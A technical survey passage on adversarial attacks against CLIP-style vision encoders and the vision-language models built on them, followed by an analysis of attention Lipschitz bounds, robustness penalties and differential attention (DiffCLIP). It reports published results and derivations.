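The ViT-L/14 row nearly matches the averages in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, so those probably describe the same model. Their agreement is weak confirmation because the two papers share a first author and a laboratory. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues provide better support in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They used ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, and changed colour values by about 2.5 steps (root mean square). CLIP's accuracy fell from 55.95% to 0.03%, and the share of images with the right class among its top five guesses fell from 83.39% to 0.21%.

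CLIP was vulnerable even on datasets with few classes. At 1/255, ViT-B/16 kept 4.8% accuracy on STL10, 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on the satellite images of EuroSAT, all of which have ten classes. It did best on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, with 7.4%, but its clean accuracy there was 48.4%, no better than guessing.

Small changes to an image work best when they alter medium and fine detail. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie and colleagues found that an attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as higher-frequency changes did at 2/255, and it left visible wavy patterns. They also report that about 89% of the gradient energy for ViT-B/16 lies in the middle and high frequencies, but this is weaker evidence because most of an image's frequency components lie there anyway. These tests include no ResNet, so they don't conflict with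 the finding that transformers rely less on fine detail than ResNets do.

A 32 × 32-pixel patch in the corner, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, cut the same model's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 0.0%. An attack that adjusted the colours of the whole image left accuracy at 2.2%.

### The same model under different attacks

As at 2/255, the parts of AutoAttack give very different results at 4/255. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie and colleagues ran six attacks on undefended CLIP, which kept these average accuracies:

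| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| APGD-CE (AutoAttack) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DLR (AutoAttack) | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| FAB (AutoAttack) | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Square (AutoAttack) | 26.9% | 17.6% |

Testing with FAB alone overstates CLIP's robustness at 4/255. CLIP keeps about 40% of its correct answers under FAB but practically none under PGD, so FAB missed a successful change within the budget for nearly every image that survived it.

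The identical FAB results at the two budgets are further evidence of this. Because FAB minimises the change to the image, a larger budget helps only if some of the changes it finds are between 2/255 and 4/255 in size. Apparently, FAB almost always found either a change within 2/255 or none within 4/255.

Square Attack uses no gradients. The 17.6% accuracy it left corresponds to a success rate of about 75% on correctly classified images, which is a serious threat from an attacker who can only query the model. Two other black-box attacks, NES and SPSA, which estimate gradients from the model's outputs, were less effective in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025). At 8/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images, they left CLIP models with 40.5% to 43.5% accuracy. One-step FGSM, which uses the real gradient, left 6.7% for ViT-B/16 and 10.2%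 for ViT-B/32, and several iterative white-box attacks left 0%.

### Attacks with and without a label

The usual attack on CLIP pushes the image away from its class prompt. With f as the image encoder, g as the text encoder and t_y as the prompt for the correct class y, it looks for the change δ within the budget that gives

$$\min_{\delta} \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_y)\right)$$

This needs a label and access to the text encoder. A label-free attack replaces the prompt's vector with the original image's own vector:

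$$\min_{\delta} \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\right)$$

The attack works on classification because training placed the image's vector near matching text. Moving that vector far from its starting point usually moves it away from the text.

Attacks that don't use the label are almost as effective as those that do. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie and colleagues used PGD at 4/255 to reduce CLIP ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 0.0% with the prompt-based attack and to 0.1% with the label-free one. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class also reduced accuracy to 0.0%, but that figure doesn't show how often the model predicted the chosen class.

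A label-free attack can also target attention. Silva and colleagues compare the attention maps of the clean and altered images in the encoder's last layer. Their attack lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atn}} = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{(N-1)^2} \sum_{r,c \ge 2} A^{\mathrm{clean}}_{h,r,c}\, A^{\mathrm{adv}}_{h,r,c}$$

where h runs over the attention heads, N is the number of tokens, and r and c are the rows and columns of the map. Starting both at 2 leaves out the class token. Suppose a patch gives three others weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the altered image keeps those weights, the row contributes 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If they become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it contributes 0.17. Lowering the sum thus moves attention from the patches that had most of it to patches that had little.

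The full attack also pushes the image's output vector away from its original value. At 8/255, disturbing attention alone reduced CLIP ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy to 1.0%, disturbing the output vector alone reduced it to 0.1%, and doing both reduced it to 0%. Disturbing attention is therefore slightly less effective than disturbing the output vector at causing misclassification, though it works better against captioning.

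### Effects on retrieval, captioning and segmentation

Many systems add their own components to a pretrained encoder. An attacker who has the encoder can disturb its output without knowing what those components do.

For retrieval, Silva and colleagues count an attack as successful when no correct caption appears among the first K results. At 2/255 on Flickr30k, their combined attack on CLIP ViT-B/16 succeeded 99.14% of the time when K was 1 and 97.66% when K was 10. CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for about 0.9% of images, close to the 0.4% under the attack that used the captions. When they attacked every image in the collection and searched it with unaltered text, the correct image was not ranked first 98.87% of the time.

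Captioning depends more on where things are in the image. Silva and colleagues used CLIP to alter images at 8/255 and gave them to BLIP-2, a captioning model that pairs an image encoder with a language model. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people and is usually multiplied by 100, as it is here. On the photograph collection COCO, the score fell from 129 to 7. Attacking attention alone lowered it to 8, and attacking the output vector alone lowered it to 19. Two earlier attacks, designed to break the match between images and text, lowered it to 88 and 98.

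Those earlier attacks may have done less harm because captioning models use the individual image tokens. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a chatbot that receives a CLIP encoder's image tokens but not its class token. They compared label-free attacks on the two kinds of token. POPE, the last test in the table, measures whether a model can tell if particular objects are in the picture, and its F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

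| Test | Unaltered | Class token attacked, 2/255 | Image tokens attacked, 2/255 | Image tokens attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| VQAv2 questions (accuracy) | 74.5% | 56.0% | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5% | 69.4% | 47.5% | 42.8% |

Attacking the class token and the image tokens together did less damage than attacking the image tokens alone, presumably because part of the attack budget went to the class token, which LLaVA never receives. Mei and colleagues also show that if the attack disturbs the class token and the image tokens equally strongly, attacking the class token changes the language model's input by at most about 3/√n times as much as attacking the image tokens, where n is the number of image tokens. With 256 image tokens, that limit is about 0.19.

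A second bound explains when a change in the encoder's output must reach the language model. If a single matrix W connects the two, a change Δz in the image tokens changes the language model's input by at least σ_min(W)‖Δz‖, where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. This is a lower bound, whereas a Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound. If σ_min(W) is above zero, any change in the image tokens changes the language model's input, though the model may still answer correctly.

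Attacks harm captioning more than question answering. Mei and colleagues suggest this is because the model relies more on the user's words when answering questions. They measured the average attention from output tokens to the instruction at 0.47 for questions and 0.35 for captions, while attention to the image was 0.08 and 0.10. Guessing may matter as much, because a model that can't interpret the picture still gets many yes/no questions right. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder of PaliGemma, a model built on SigLIP, which is a successor to CLIP. With colour changes of about 2.5 steps, PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions, from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on the rest. Its CIDEr score for captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4.

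Attacks did less damage to CLIP in segmentation, which labels each region of an image. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie and colleagues scored segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. A label-free attack at 4/255 lowered this score from 37.7% to 20.8%. The attack pushed the image away from its original vector, and one aimed at the patch tokens might have done more damage. Attacking the patch tokens did do more damage to DINOv2, a transformer trained without text. Pulfer and colleagues lowered its segmentation score from 81.4% to 19.2% by attacking the class token, and to 11.6% by attacking the patch tokens.

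They also compared this patch-token attack on DINOv2 with attacks designed for one task:

| Attack on DINOv2 ViT-S | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Built for classification | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Built for segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Label-free, on patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |

The label-free attack came close to the best result on both tasks with a single altered image. It can also be faster when the complete system includes a large language model. Mei and colleagues took 5.3 hours to attack LLaVA's encoder on COCO, which reduced the CIDEr score to 5.5. An ensemble of attacks on the whole system reduced it to 3.1 but would have taken an estimated 41.9 hours. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, the encoder attack reduced accuracy to 9.4% and the ensemble reduced it to 0.0%, so access to the complete model still helps the attacker.

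With a larger budget, an attacker can target one object in the scene. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie and colleagues ran such an attack with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. LLaVA then identified the original object in 21.3% of captions and 22.6% of answers, down from 100% before the attack. Qwen3-VL, which has a different vision encoder, identified it in 28.7% of captions and 37.9% of answers.

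### Transfer to other encoders

These success rates depend on using the images against the encoder they were made to fool. Silva and colleagues made images to fool CLIP ViT-B/16 and tried them on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. Their combined attack succeeded in only 6.4% of image-to-text searches, while the best rival attack, which also used the captions, succeeded in 11.2%.

Mei and colleagues found similar limits for captioning, even with perturbations of 16/255. Images made to fool ordinary CLIP lowered the CIDEr score of Qwen-VL, a predecessor of Qwen3-VL, from 138.5 to 131.4. MiniGPT-4 was more vulnerable, and its score fell from 96.7 to 53.3. Images made with an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP transferred much better, lowering Qwen-VL's score to 102.8 and MiniGPT-4's to 9.5.

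Fine-tuning a public encoder can protect against attacks designed on the original, but only if it changes the model enough. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on three transformers other than CLIP. Under label-free attacks, the models kept 10.4% to 15.6% accuracy when fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After full fine-tuning, they kept 84.5% to 92.4%. This protection depends on keeping the fine-tuned weights secret, because an attacker who obtained them could attack the model directly.

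### Attacks on the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder is also vulnerable. Text has no equivalent of a tiny colour change, so *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a change by counting the characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Its test attack tries positions throughout the sentence, then tries different characters at the most promising ones.

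CLIP ViT-L/14 sorted news items from the AG-News dataset by topic with 44.5% accuracy when an attacker could change one character per item. Fine-tuning the text encoder on altered sentences raised that accuracy to 63.3%. Making only the image encoder more robust did not protect the text encoder.

In ordinary zero-shot classification, the developer writes the prompts, so outsiders cannot alter them. Text attacks matter more for search engines and image generators, where users supply the text. Some versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion use a CLIP text encoder, and changing one character can make a generator draw a different object. Sometimes the different object is correct because the change has turned one word into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded changes that created new English words from their retrieval and image-generation tests. Their hardened models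 found the right match about ten percentage points more often than ordinary CLIP in retrieval with two changed characters.

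## How an attention layer amplifies or damps a small change

A change to an image's pixels reaches an attention layer as a shift in its input tokens. The layer may amplify or damp that shift, depending on the tokens and on how it distributes its attention. Its local Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of output shift to input shift for small changes around a given input.

### How a change passes through the layer

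Changing one token affects a head's weighted averages in two ways. The token's value changes, and every token that attends to it picks up part of that change. The attention scores also change, which alters how much each token contributes to the averages.

A shift in the attention weights changes the output most when the tokens' values differ a lot. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between values of 10 and −10, so its output is 0. If an attack moves the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, the output becomes 1. With values of 10 and 9, the same shift only moves the output from 9.5 to 9.55.

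### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so no single number limits how much it can amplify a small change across all inputs. Their proof uses a token at zero, whose attention scores are all zero, so it attends equally to every token. Moving it slightly away from zero shifts its attention from some tokens to others, and the output changes more when those tokens are more spread out.

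If an attention layer's tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10 and all its learned weights are 1, the first token's output is 0. Moving that token to 0.01 changes its scores to about 0, 0.1 and −0.1 and raises its output to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the token. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the layer amplifies very small changes by a factor of about 6,700. This factor has no upper limit, because the tokens can always be further apart.

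Attention does have a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range. Transformers normally ensure this with layer normalisation, which rescales each token before the attention step. For n tokens of length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the constant of one attention head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W^V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}$$

where A = W^Q(W^K)ᵀ/√d combines the query and key matrices, and the norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This bound grows roughly as √n. Cutting a 224 × 224 image into 16-pixel patches instead of 32-pixel ones raises the number of patches from 49 to 196 and so about doubles the bound, if everything else stays the same.

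Castin and colleagues also showed that some inputs reach this rate of growth at realistic lengths. In the language model BERT, they found that the local constant on real text grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n, so four times as many tokens raised it by about 40%. They did not measure vision transformers. If all the tokens are identical and the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the constant is exactly 1 however many tokens there are.

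### A bound that depends on the attention map

Castin and colleagues' bound is the same whether a head concentrates its attention or spreads it out. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that includes the attention map:

$$\|J(X)\| \le \|W^V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\|M(p_i)\|\right)$$

X is the matrix of tokens, and J(X) is the Jacobian of the head's output, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The norm of J(X) is the local Lipschitz constant for vanishingly small changes. P is the attention map, and its i-th row, p_i, holds the weights that token i gives to all the tokens. M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of softmax, where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

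The two terms in brackets correspond to the two effects of changing a token. ‖P‖ limits how much the output can change while the attention weights stay fixed. The longer term limits the effect of moving the weights:

1. A change in the tokens changes the scores by a factor of at most 2‖X‖‖A‖. The 2 is there because each token supplies both a query and a key.
2. Softmax turns the change in scores into a change in weights. For token i, the factor is at most ‖M(p_i)‖, and the bound uses the largest value in any row.
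3. The new weights change the average of the tokens, by a factor of at most ‖X‖.

Both terms are multiplied by ‖W^V‖ because the output passes through the value matrix. For a layer with several heads, the sum of the heads' bounds is a valid bound for the layer before the final output matrix is applied.

Yudin and colleagues compared their bound with earlier ones on ViT-L, using 5,000 ImageNet images and 196 tokens, and found theirs tighter across heads and layers. One of the earlier bounds, from *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), includes a factor of N(N + 1), where N is the number of tokens. With 196 tokens, that factor alone is 38,612.

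In theory, the newer bound can be looser than Castin and colleagues', because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, while their bound grows only as the square root. In practice, the softmax term was small enough to make the newer bound tighter on ViT-L and in the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, which processed 1,500 tokens per image.

### When softmax is most sensitive

For two tokens with weights p and 1 − p, the norm of M is 2p(1 − p). It is largest for an even split:

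$$M(0.5,\,0.5)=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|M\|=0.5$$

Raising the first score by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.55 and 0.45. If the weights start at 0.99 and 0.01, the same change raises the larger weight only to about 0.992. The norm of M at these starting weights is 0.0198.

With more tokens, an even split among k of them gives a norm of 1/k. Here are some other cases, calculated from the definition of M:

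| Attention weights of one token | ‖M(p)‖ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 on one token, 0.01 on another | 0.02 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 on another | 0.18 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on one token, the rest spread evenly over 195 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 on each of ten tokens | 0.1 |
| Equal weight on all 196 tokens | 0.005 |

Softmax is most sensitive when a token splits its attention about evenly between two others, and it is insensitive when attention is nearly uniform or almost entirely on one token. A head's sensitivity therefore rises and then falls as its attention goes from uniform to fully focused on one token.

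Whatever the attention weights, a small change in the attention scores changes the softmax output by at most half as much. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that this limit holds for every ℓp norm and cannot be lowered. Many earlier papers used a limit of 1, which made their bounds on the softmax step twice as large as necessary.

Calculating ‖M(p)‖ exactly for every row of every head would be slow, so Yudin and colleagues use a formula that needs only the two largest weights, p₁ and p₂:

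$$\|M(p)\| \le g_1(p) = p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$$

For weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.35, and the exact value is about 0.334. On ViT-L the formula was off by 3.5% on average. An earlier formula, 2p₁(1 − p₁), was off by 85%.

The bound uses the largest value of ‖M(p_i)‖ in the whole map, so a single token whose attention is split can make it large. This is cautious, because an attacker may not be able to exploit that token. The bound also covers only a single softmax map, so it does not apply directly to differential attention, which subtracts one map from another.

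### Why focus alone does not settle the matter

The other terms can cancel the benefit of a small softmax term. ‖P‖ is larger when many tokens concentrate their attention on the same token. If all 196 tokens put their full weight on one token, a change in that token reaches every output undiminished, and the combined change, measured as a straight-line distance across all the outputs, is √196 = 14 times the original. With uniform attention, each output receives only 1/196 of a change in one token, and ‖P‖ has its minimum value of 1.

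Focused attention raises ‖P‖ when many tokens concentrate on the same target. If every token attends only to itself, attention is completely concentrated, but ‖P‖ is still 1.

This helps explain why two accounts of attention's sensitivity seem to conflict. Yudin and colleagues argue that highly concentrated attention is stabilising, which is true of the softmax term. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which attention is least sensitive when it is uniform and most sensitive when all the weight is on one token. That matches the behaviour of ‖P‖ when the tokens all attend to the same token. They also describe an attack that directs every token's attention to one token controlled by an adversarial patch, which is the arrangement that makes ‖P‖ largest.

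Sharpening attention can also raise ‖A‖. One way for a model to sharpen its attention is to learn larger query or key weights, which multiply all the scores. As Nair shows, multiplying the scores by a factor multiplies the derivative of softmax by the same factor, on top of its effect on the weights. The product ‖A‖‖M(p)‖ shows the net result. In these examples, ‖A‖ starts at 1 and doubles:

| Scores before and after | Largest weight before and after | ‖A‖‖M(p)‖ before and after |
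|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.25 to 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| (5, 5) to (10, 10) | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.00 |

Sharpening makes the head less sensitive in the first example, where one token already has a clear lead. It makes the head about twice as sensitive when the lead is small, and exactly twice as sensitive when two tokens are tied, because scaling tied scores leaves them equal.

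Uniform attention does not guarantee stability either. In the example with tokens of 0, 10 and −10, the first token attends equally to all three, so ‖M(p)‖ is only 1/3. But ‖X‖² is 200, so the bound is about 134, and the true local constant is about 67.

### What a bound can guarantee

A Lipschitz constant can rule out attacks only in combination with the model's margin. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call the safe distance that the two guarantee a certificate. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is

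$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the full list of class scores. The factor √2 allows for the top score falling while its rival rises. With a margin of 5 and L = 2, no change with an ℓ2 norm below about 1.77 can alter the answer. That covers every attack that moves each colour value of a 224 × 224 image by at most one step, which has a norm of 1.52 or less. With L = 200, the distance shrinks to 0.018, and the certificate covers hardly anything.

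For an ordinary vision transformer, the known value of L is probably far too large. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard (*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, 2026), so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Multiplying the layers' bounds is easy, but the result is usually far too high. Twelve layers with a bound of 2 each give 4,096. Researchers who want useful certificates therefore usually modify the attention layer and constrain its weights.

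Yudin and colleagues' bound is also limited to vanishingly small changes at one input. To rule out every attack within 2/255, it would have to hold for every image within that distance of the input. As the image changes, a head that clearly favoured one token might reach a tie between tokens and become much more sensitive.

An attack can fail even when the bound is large, because the worst change in the tokens may be impossible to produce with a small change in the pixels, or may not change the predicted class. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties, since a model can be hard to fool even if no one can prove it. A certificate guarantees only that small changes to the image will not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

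Giving attention a finite global Lipschitz constant doesn't necessarily make a model harder to attack. Kim and colleagues designed a version with this property that scores tokens by the distance between them instead of their dot product. Hu and colleagues tested it in a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10 without attacked images. Under two-step PGD at 2/255, its accuracy was 18.8%, compared with 31.9% for ordinary attention. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 90.7% compared with 93.0%. The design requires the same matrix for queries and keys, which Hu and colleagues consider too restrictive.

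### Training models to be less sensitive

Hu and colleagues tried to reduce sensitivity with SpecFormer, which adds a training penalty on the squared norms of the query, key and value matrices. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, SpecFormer raised ViT-B's accuracy under two-step PGD at 2/255 from 14.1% to 27.5%. Clean accuracy rose from 78.2% to 85.7%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 5.9% to 6.6%.

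Yudin and colleagues penalise the softmax term instead. Their method, JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization), takes the logarithm of the largest g₁ among the rows of each head and adds up the results over all heads and layers. The penalty pushes the largest weight in a row away from intermediate values. If training lowers a head's largest g₁ to 0.16, for example, the largest weight in each of its rows must be at most 0.2 or at least 0.8.

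A second version penalises a ratio between g₁ and the corresponding quantity for the k-th largest weight, which favours spreading attention evenly over at least k tokens. Yudin and colleagues tested both versions on ViT-B, starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet. Imagenette, the second dataset in the table, contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and penalty | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
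|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 91.05% | 27.47% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| CIFAR-100, SpecFormer on all three matrices | 90.06% | 28.08% | 12.61% | 3.05% |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin on g₁ | 88.83% | 32.58% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin ratio, k = 10 | 91.08% | 30.29% | 15.47% | 2.45% |
| Imagenette, none | 98.00% | 45.02% | 15.13% | 6.86% |
| Imagenette, SpecFormer on queries only | 98.12% | 45.76% | 15.98% | 7.31% |
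| Imagenette, JaSMin ratio, k = 30 | 97.07% | 48.18% | 20.67% | 10.62% |
| Imagenette, JaSMin ratio, k = 70 | 96.37% | 46.01% | 18.55% | 11.95% |

JaSMin improved accuracy under every attack in the table, but AutoAttack still succeeded on the large majority of images the models had classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, its success rate on those images fell only from about 97.7% to 95.9% with the strongest JaSMin result. On Imagenette, it fell from about 93% to 88%.

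The PGD results greatly overstate the models' robustness. Yudin and colleagues ran PGD for only four steps, and at 2/255 the unpenalised CIFAR-100 model kept 27.47% accuracy. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the same model's accuracy was 2.10%, so PGD missed successful attacks on most of the images that the model still classified correctly. Penalising softmax sensitivity could also weaken the gradients that PGD follows, so that successful changes still exist but are harder to find. AutoAttack ran for ten steps, and a longer run might have lowered accuracy further.

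SpecFormer had much less effect in these tests than in Hu and colleagues' own, perhaps because in theirs it partly made up for weaker training. Without a penalty, their ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR-100, about 13 points below the model Yudin and colleagues used. JaSMin did not have a clear advantage over SpecFormer on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the best AutoAttack result was 4.38% for both methods, and SpecFormer had the higher clean accuracy, at 97.72% compared with 96.71%.

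Yudin and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norm of the whole CIFAR-100 model except the step that turns patches into tokens. JaSMin lowered the norm considerably, while SpecFormer hardly changed its average. JaSMin therefore reduced the model's local sensitivity, as the theory predicts, but stopped few AutoAttack attacks at 2/255. The norm describes very small changes around the original image, and the margins may also have shrunk during training.

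Adversarial training had a much larger effect. When Hu and colleagues trained ViT-B on attacked CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy was 61.2% on clean images, 30.2% under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 26.1% under AutoAttack. Adding the SpecFormer penalty lowered these figures to 54.9%, 27.7% and 22.8%, and it also lowered all three on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 82.7% to 87.2% but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 48.3% to 48.8%.

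## Differential attention and its gains on unaltered images

Softmax gives even irrelevant tokens a weight above zero, and these small weights add up when there are many tokens. If one patch of a 196-patch image scores 5 points higher than all the others, it gets about 43% of the attention, and the other 195 patches share the remaining 57%. Differential attention is meant to remove this unwanted weight by computing a second attention map and subtracting part of it from the first.

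Tianzhu Ye, Li Dong and colleagues introduced the design for language models in *Differential Transformer* (2024), presented at the ICLR 2025 conference. They call the unwanted weight "attention noise." In one test, a model had to find an answer inside a long text. When the answer came at the end, an ordinary transformer gave 9% of its attention to the answer and 49% to noise, compared with 40% and 1% for a model with differential attention.

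### How the subtraction works

A differential attention head multiplies the tokens X by learned matrices to get two sets of queries and keys, Q₁ and K₁ and Q₂ and K₂, but only one set of values, V. Each pair of queries and keys produces its own attention map:

$$A_1=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad A_2=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The head then subtracts λ times A₂ from A₁ and uses the result to combine the values:

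$$\mathrm{DiffAttn}(X)=(A_1-\lambda A_2)V$$

To keep the model the same size, Ye and colleagues halved the number of heads and made each head's values twice as wide.

Suppose an image has three tokens, one on the object and two on the background, and λ is 0.8. The table shows one row of each map, with two possible versions of A₂.

| | Object | Background 1 | Background 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
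| A₁ | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1 |
| A₂, version a | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| A₁ − 0.8A₂, version a | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| A₂, version b | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| A₁ − 0.8A₂, version b | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

In version a, the background weights cancel exactly, leaving only the object. In version b, one background token has a negative weight, so the head subtracts that token's value from its output. Ordinary attention cannot do this because softmax weights are always positive.

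The new weights add up to 1 − λ, here 0.2, so the head's output is usually smaller than before. The original design therefore rescales each head's output to a standard size and multiplies it by a constant. In a test with 1.4-billion-parameter language models, the differential transformer had a lower loss than the ordinary one only with the rescaling. Its loss was 3.062 with the rescaling and 3.122 without it, compared with 3.087 for the ordinary transformer.

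The model learns λ during training through the formula

$$\lambda=\exp(\lambda_{q_1}\cdot\lambda_{k_1})-\exp(\lambda_{q_2}\cdot\lambda_{k_2})+\lambda_{\mathrm{init}}$$

where the four vectors in the exponents are learned and λ_init is a constant. All heads in a layer share one λ. Takahashi and colleagues start every layer at 0.8 in their robustness study and describe this as the default of the original design. The original default actually depends on the layer number l:

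$$\lambda_{\mathrm{init}}=0.8-0.6\,e^{-0.3(l-1)}$$

This gives 0.2 in the first layer, 0.36 in the second and 0.78 in the twelfth. The choice of starting value hardly affected language modelling loss, which was 3.065 when every layer started at 0.8 and 3.066 when every layer started at 0.5.

### Results in language models

Ye and colleagues estimated that a differential transformer needs only about 65% of the parameters or training text to reach the same loss as an ordinary one. A differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with about 11 billion. When a text contained six facts and the model had to retrieve two of them, accuracy was 85% with differential attention and 55% without it.

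The differential model's summaries and answers also contained fewer claims that contradicted or went beyond the source text. On the news dataset XSum, GPT-4o judged 53% of the differential model's summaries accurate, compared with 44% of the ordinary model's. With only 100 samples per dataset, a nine-point gap could be chance, but the differential model did better on all six datasets.

It reached these results with much smaller attention scores. The largest before softmax was 38.8, compared with 318 in the ordinary transformer. A differential head can sharpen its attention by subtraction, without scaling up its scores.

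### DiffViT and DiffCLIP

Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) built *DiffCLIP* by replacing every attention layer in both encoders of a CLIP ViT-B/16 with differential attention. The vectors that set λ, which starts at 0.8 in every layer, add only about 0.003% to the number of parameters. They trained DiffCLIP and an ordinary CLIP from scratch with the same settings on two collections of captioned web images, CC3M and CC12M, which had about 2.3 million and 7.9 million image–caption pairs respectively when they downloaded them.

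The table gives their average results. Linear probing keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of it for the new task. Few-shot classification uses a handful of labelled examples per class. The retrieval rows show how often a correct match appeared among the first five results.

| Test | CLIP, CC3M | DiffCLIP, CC3M | CLIP, CC12M | DiffCLIP, CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ImageNet | 13.6% | 14.4% | 31.8% | 33.8% |
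| Linear probing, nine datasets | 63.8% | 64.8% | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| Few-shot, nine datasets | 73.9% | 74.6% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Finding images from text | 28.9% | 30.1% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Finding text from images | 38.3% | 40.1% | 69.4% | 70.1% |

DiffCLIP did worse than CLIP in 8 of the 36 linear-probing and few-shot comparisons, although Hammoud and Ghanem write that it "consistently outperforms" CLIP. With CC12M training, its linear-probing accuracy was 3.5 points higher than CLIP's on pet breeds, but 2.4 points lower on aircraft models, 1.3 lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 lower on CIFAR-100. Hammoud and Ghanem report no repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The 2.0-point gain on zero-shot ImageNet is more convincing.

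Most of the benefit seems to come from the image encoder. A version with differential attention only in that encoder gained 1.9 points on zero-shot ImageNet, nearly as much as the full DiffCLIP, and did better at finding the text that matches an image. Using a layer-dependent starting value for λ instead of 0.8 in every layer raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by a further 0.8 points.

On MMVP-VLM, a test of visual details such as an object's orientation, DiffCLIP scored 27.6% and CLIP scored 21.9%. Hammoud and Ghanem also connected each image encoder to a small language model and used POPE to test whether the models reported objects that were not in the image. Both had accuracy between 50.1% and 50.5% and identified at least 98% of the objects that were present. A model that nearly always answered yes would get similar scores, because half of the correct answers on POPE are yes, so the differences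 between the two models are no evidence for DiffCLIP.

All of these models are weak by current standards. The original CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet after training on about 50 times as many pairs as CC12M supplied. Hammoud and Ghanem leave open whether the gains persist with larger models and datasets.

There is less evidence for DiffViT, the vision transformer with differential attention. Takahashi and colleagues trained small versions, mostly with a single attention layer, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 300 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.1% when λ started at 0.5, 87.0% at 0.8 and 85.2% at 0.9. They don't give the clean accuracy of the matching ordinary ViT, so these figures can't show whether differential attention helped.

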